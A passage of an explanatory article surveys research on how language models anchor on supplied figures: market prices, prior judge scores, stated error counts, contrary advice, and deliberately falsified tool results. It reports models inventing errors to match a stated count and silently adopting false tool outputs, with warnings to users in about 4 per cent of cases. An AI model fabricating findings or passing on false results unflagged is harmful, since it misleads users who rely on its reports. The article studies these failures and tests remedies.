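That last figure is suspiciously large. The prompt limited adjustments to 3 in either direction, so a model that obeyed could be at most 3 further from the truth than the analysts' average. For the error to rise by 10.8, the analysts' average must have been off by at least 7.8 on average. Most companies earn far less than $7.80 per share in a quarter, so a few extreme or mismatched records probably dominate the result.

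Comparisons with individual analysts are less sensitive to such records. The adjusted forecasts beat the median analyst about as often as the direct ones did, but beat the best analyst 7.4 percentage points less often. A forecast near the middle of a group is seldom the most accurate. For a typical company, starting from the consensus seems to have made forecasts more like the analysts' without making them more accurate.

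Prediction markets provide a better test because their prices are good forecasts. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents on the dollar implies a probability of about 70 per cent. ForecastBench, a benchmark for forecasting systems, takes some of its questions from such markets. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the leading systems put the current crowd forecast in the model's prompt.

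Murphy compared these systems with a baseline that uses no model and simply repeats the market's forecast. The scores come from two formulas:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A perfect forecaster has a Brier Index of 100, and one that always says 50 per cent has an index of 50. The table shows how three models scored on 200 market questions when they could search the web and had the market price in their prompt. In the last column, they also kept a running summary of the evidence and their current estimate.

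| Forecaster | Brier Index | With running summary |
|---|---|---|
| Market price, copied | 81.5 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4 | 79.8 |

Without the summary, all three models scored slightly worse than they would have by copying the price they had been shown. Even Murphy's full system, which ranked first in the comparison, was not significantly better than copying on these questions. Its clear advantage came from questions about economic and other statistics, which have no market price to copy.

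Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found that how useful the market price is to a model depends on what other information the model has. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, copying the price gave a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better).

| What the model could use | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Web search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

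A model that couldn't search improved when it saw the price but still did worse than the price alone, so it probably gave the price too little weight. With search, the model had its own evidence, and combining that with the price worked better than using either alone. Schoenegger and colleagues reported something similar about older models in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024). The models forecast more accurately after seeing the median human forecast, but a simple average of the human and machine forecasts did better still.

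### Estimating the correct weight

Once the outcomes are known, it is possible to calculate how much weight a reference value deserved. Alur and colleagues looked for the mix of market price and model forecast that would have given the lowest Brier score. With only two forecasts to combine, the best weight on the price is:

weight on price = sum of (outcome − forecast) × (price − forecast) ÷ sum of (price − forecast)²

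If the answer is below 0 or above 1, the weight is set to 0 or 1 respectively. The weight is high when outcomes tend to fall on the price's side of the model's forecast. Subtracting this weight from the weight the model actually gave the price would give the excess weight, which is anchoring in the strict sense.

| Questions | Weight on model's forecast | Weight on price |
|---|---|---|
| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.87 | 0.14 |
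| 1,610 from busier markets | 0.33 | 0.67 |

On the second set, if the model's forecast is 40 per cent and the market price implies 70, the best combination is about 60 per cent. Combining them this way gave a Brier score of 0.106, compared with 0.111 for the price alone and 0.126 for the model alone. A forecast can therefore be worth including even when it is less accurate than the figure it is combined with.

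The forecasts in the first row seem to have come from a version of the system that had already seen the price, so the low weight of 0.14 measures only what the price could still add, rather than its full value. The estimate is also very uncertain because there were so few questions, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.58.

The same calculation gives InfoBid's tier average a weight of exactly 1, whatever the starting estimate, because the tier average is the true average of the values being estimated. An analyst consensus or a market price is not guaranteed to match the true average.

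### Earlier scores and stated counts

Developers often use one language model to judge another's work, and a judge may see the score that an earlier judge gave. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 texts out of 5. In some prompts, the researchers added a note that the text was a revision and gave a prior score. They presented this score as genuine but had drawn it at random from between 0 and 3.99.

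Seven of the eight models gave lower marks when shown the note. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Some reduction may be reasonable if a judge treats the score as credible, though a score for an earlier draft is weak evidence about a revised one.

In some cases a prior score lowered the models' marks without drawing them toward its value. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's average mark fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and the drop was almost the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. Perhaps the model was marking down a text that had apparently failed before. On a summarising task, however, each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's mark by about 0.27. A warning to ignore the note removed this relationship but not the overall drop, which was 0.43 points without the warning and 0.46 with it.

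Kapetanovic and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 sort business messages into three categories, with human labels as the correct answers. On messages that an older classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 chose the right category 21.6 per cent of the time by itself and 11.3 per cent of the time when it saw the classifier's wrong label. On messages that the classifier had got right, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a false label, which changed 17 of its 167 correct answers to the false one.

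This harm is real, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4.1 relied on the labels too much. Across both groups, GPT-4.1 was correct about 49 per cent of the time without a label, almost the same as the older classifier's 50 per cent. A judge that knew this would have good reason to give weight to the classifier's labels. The experiment showed GPT-4.1 only wrong labels, so it measured the harm from following them and not the benefit of following correct ones.

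Matching a supplied number can also make work look better than it is. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages. One prompt overstated the number of errors by two and another understated it by two. Between the low prompt and the high one, the number of errors that GPT and Claude models reported rose by 82 to 94 per cent of the difference between the two supplied figures. The two Gemini models' counts changed by about 5 per cent of that difference or less, but these models missed many errors under every prompt.

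In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one when it was given no count. Told there were six, it listed the same error and invented five more. Giving the models the true count raised agreement with the correct number of errors by an average of 0.22 on a score from 0 to 1, but raised the quality of the corrections by only 0.04. Yang points out that the models may simply have been following instructions, since the prompt told them to find exactly that many errors.

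### Advice that contradicts the model

The correct response to advice is easier to calculate when the prompt states how reliable the adviser is. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then told the models the answer and accuracy of a second model, which they had invented so that they could choose both figures.

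If the model's confidence in its first answer is *c* and the adviser's accuracy is *r*, an ideal observer who hears the adviser disagree should end up with:

new confidence = *c*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*r*]

If the model is 75 per cent confident and an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy chooses the other latitude, its confidence should fall to about 56 per cent and it should keep its answer. But on average, opposing advice moved the confidence of Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, 2.58 times as far as it should have. A fall 2.58 times as large would take confidence to about 27 per cent, and the model would switch. Supporting advice moved its confidence only 1.095 times as far as it should have.

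An adviser with 50 per cent accuracy on a two-way question is no better than a coin toss, so the formula leaves confidence unchanged. Yet when such an adviser disagreed, Gemma usually switched its answer if its initial confidence was below about 77 per cent. This is close to anchoring in the strict sense because the advice deserved no weight, although the reference was an answer rather than a number.

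Gemma couldn't see its first answer in these tests, and it changed its mind 85 per cent of the time after opposing advice. When it could see its first answer, that fell to 39 per cent. Seeing the answer made Gemma more confident even without advice, and after allowing for this, opposing advice still had twice the effect it should have had. GPT-4o showed the same two tendencies. People, by contrast, usually give advice too little weight. InfoBid's bidders had no earlier estimate to refer to when they saw the average, so they resembled Gemma when its first answer was hidden and it was easiest to sway.

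### False results from tools

Agents get many of their figures from tools, and a tool's answer looks authoritative whether or not it is right. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) let 14 models use a web search, a program that ran code, and a sub-agent (a second model that summarised documents for them). The researchers replaced the key part of each tool's result with something plausible but false. For example, search results might name a former German chancellor as the current one.

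| Tool | Adopted the false result | Adopted it on questions the model got right unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The models were less likely to adopt absurd results, but they still did so in 12.6 per cent of searches, including some that gave the chancellor's name as "11".

A model that adopts a false search result may still be following a sensible policy. Six of the models answered about 53 per cent of the search questions correctly unaided and 94 per cent with correct results. For them, always believing the search would give more correct answers than never using it, unless more than about 44 per cent of results were false. For code, where they got 86 per cent right unaided, the limit is about 14 per cent.

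The last column of the table is therefore better evidence of overreliance than the middle one, though a model has only hints, in many cases strong ones, about which of its own answers are right. When two Qwen models that wrote out their reasoning adopted a false result from code, the reasoning mentioned a conflict in at least 88 per cent of runs and the correct value in 64 to 73 per cent. Across all the models, only about 4 per cent of the answers that adopted a false result from search or code included a warning to the user.

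Whether a model adopts a false figure can also depend on whether a tool or the user supplies it. Six models adopted false code output 40.2 per cent of the time when the code tool returned it, but 1.8 per cent of the time when the user supplied the same output. The two situations differed in other ways, including whether the model had access to the tool, but such a large gap is hard to justify by the figure's reliability. For false search results, the source made little difference.

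Greater ability may not reduce this reliance. In *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026), small Qwen2.5 models sorted scientific papers by subject with help from a graph neural network, a program that makes predictions from the links between papers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave the same answer as the tool 60 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the 3-billion model and 98 per cent for the 7-billion one.

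Deferring to the network was usually better than unaided judgement, because the network was more accurate than even the largest model working alone. But for papers that mostly cited others in the same subject, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model that looked up the neighbouring papers' subjects was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the version that used the network. The network could also supply a score to flag doubtful predictions, but in 83 per cent of cases the largest model made only one request, read the predicted subject and stopped.

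The models were all small by current standards, and the prompt encouraged them to use the tool. Yang, Song and their co-authors found that larger models generally adopted false results less often, though not with every tool. But in a smaller test, four more capable models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) each adopted about half of the false search results.

### Which remedies help

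Yang and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt with six models. The table shows how often the models adopted false results.

| Instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare results with what you know | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Check conflicting results with further tool use | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

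Comparing results with prior knowledge had the largest effect in the search and sub-agent settings, but it also made the models less likely to accept correct results. Accuracy fell from 94.2 to 90.9 per cent with honest search results and from 68.1 to 63.7 per cent with honest sub-agents. Asking for further checks was less effective in those two settings but did not reduce accuracy, so it is probably the better default.

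Labelling search results by reliability did little to stop the models from adopting false ones. They adopted 70.3 per cent of false results labelled "Low" reliability and 74.9 per cent of those labelled "High". Numerical labels had even less effect, with rates of 71.5 per cent for a stated reliability of 0.10 and 73.7 per cent for 0.95. A model with calibrated reliance would give far less weight to a source rated 0.10 than to one rated 0.95.

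Further training brought only small gains. The most consistent method, which trained models to prefer answers that resisted false results, reduced adoption of those results by 1.1 to 4.7 percentage points. The largest reduction came with a 1.7-point drop in accuracy when the supplied results were correct.

Yet the models seem to contain information they don't use. Yang and colleagues could distinguish correct from false code results almost perfectly from the internal activations of three models. Changing those activations during a run generally made the models adopt false results less often, but the strongest changes also made them less accurate when the tool was right.

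Another approach is to have a separate program decide when to trust the tool. Wang and Vemuri tested a simple rule that switched from the network to the neighbouring papers' subjects when those subjects mostly agreed. The rule raised accuracy from 71 to 83 per cent on the papers where the neighbours' subjects were most useful, but it lowered accuracy on other papers, and overall accuracy fell from 48.1 to 47.5 per cent. Such a rule must recognise when the tool is wrong, and the usual signs of uncertainty identified only a minority of those cases.

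### A false average in an auction

The cost of a false average in an auction is easy to calculate. Suppose two bidders are in the high tier, their values average 0.864, and everyone else bids much less. If the auctioneer discloses the true average and both bid it, one of them wins at random and pays 0.864. The item is worth that much to the winner on average, so they break even.

Suppose the auctioneer says the average is 0.95. If both bidders believe this and bid 0.95, the winner pays 0.95 for an item worth 0.864 on average and loses 0.086. The seller gains exactly what the winner loses, about 10 per cent of the honest price. Welfare doesn't change, because the item still goes to one of the same two bidders at random.

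A bidder that moved its estimate only part of the way toward the disclosed average would be safer. If both bidders started from 0.75, GPT-4o's estimate from the "high" label alone, and gave the false average a weight of 0.39, as people typically give advice, they would bid 0.828 and the winner would gain 0.036 on average. The winner would lose money on average only at weights above 0.57. But when the auctioneer is honest, a rival that believed the true average would outbid a cautious bidder every time.

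The loss also depends on both bidders making the same mistake. If one bids 0.95 and the other avoids the mistake and bids 0.864, the first wins but pays only 0.864, and breaks even on average. A second-price auction gives a bidder some protection against a false average if it alone is mistaken, but none if its closest rival relies on the same figure, which is likely when the same model plays every bidder.

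### The interests of whoever supplies the number

The auctioneer in this example profits from overstating the average and has no reason to understate it, since that would lower the price. Bidders should therefore be more suspicious of a surprisingly high average than of a surprisingly low one. A market price or an independent valuer's estimate may be just as inaccurate, but its errors are less likely to consistently favour the seller.

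If bidders know that the seller would report 0.95 whatever the truth, they learn nothing from the report and should rely on what they already knew. A seller that can't show it is honest then gains nothing by lying. It also loses the extra revenue that truthful pooling can bring, because that revenue depends on bidders believing what they are told.

It is less clear that language models would reason this way. Chu and Huang describe work by Wu and colleagues (2025) in which models took speakers' motives into account in controlled tasks, but less consistently in realistic advertising. Making the motives more prominent helped. But even an explicit warning may not be enough. In the negotiations described earlier, GPT-4o recovered only a small part of its loss when told in the prompt that the seller was opening high on purpose.

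A bidder that keeps records can check the disclosed average against what the items it wins turn out to be worth, without guessing at the auctioneer's motives. If values typically differ from the true average by about 0.08, chance would usually produce a gap of only about 0.025 between the mean value of ten items won and the disclosed average, while the false average would produce a gap of about 0.086. Advertisers would need many more wins, because whether one viewer buys is weak evidence of what the advert was worth. An agent that has no record of previous auctions could be overcharged indefinitely.
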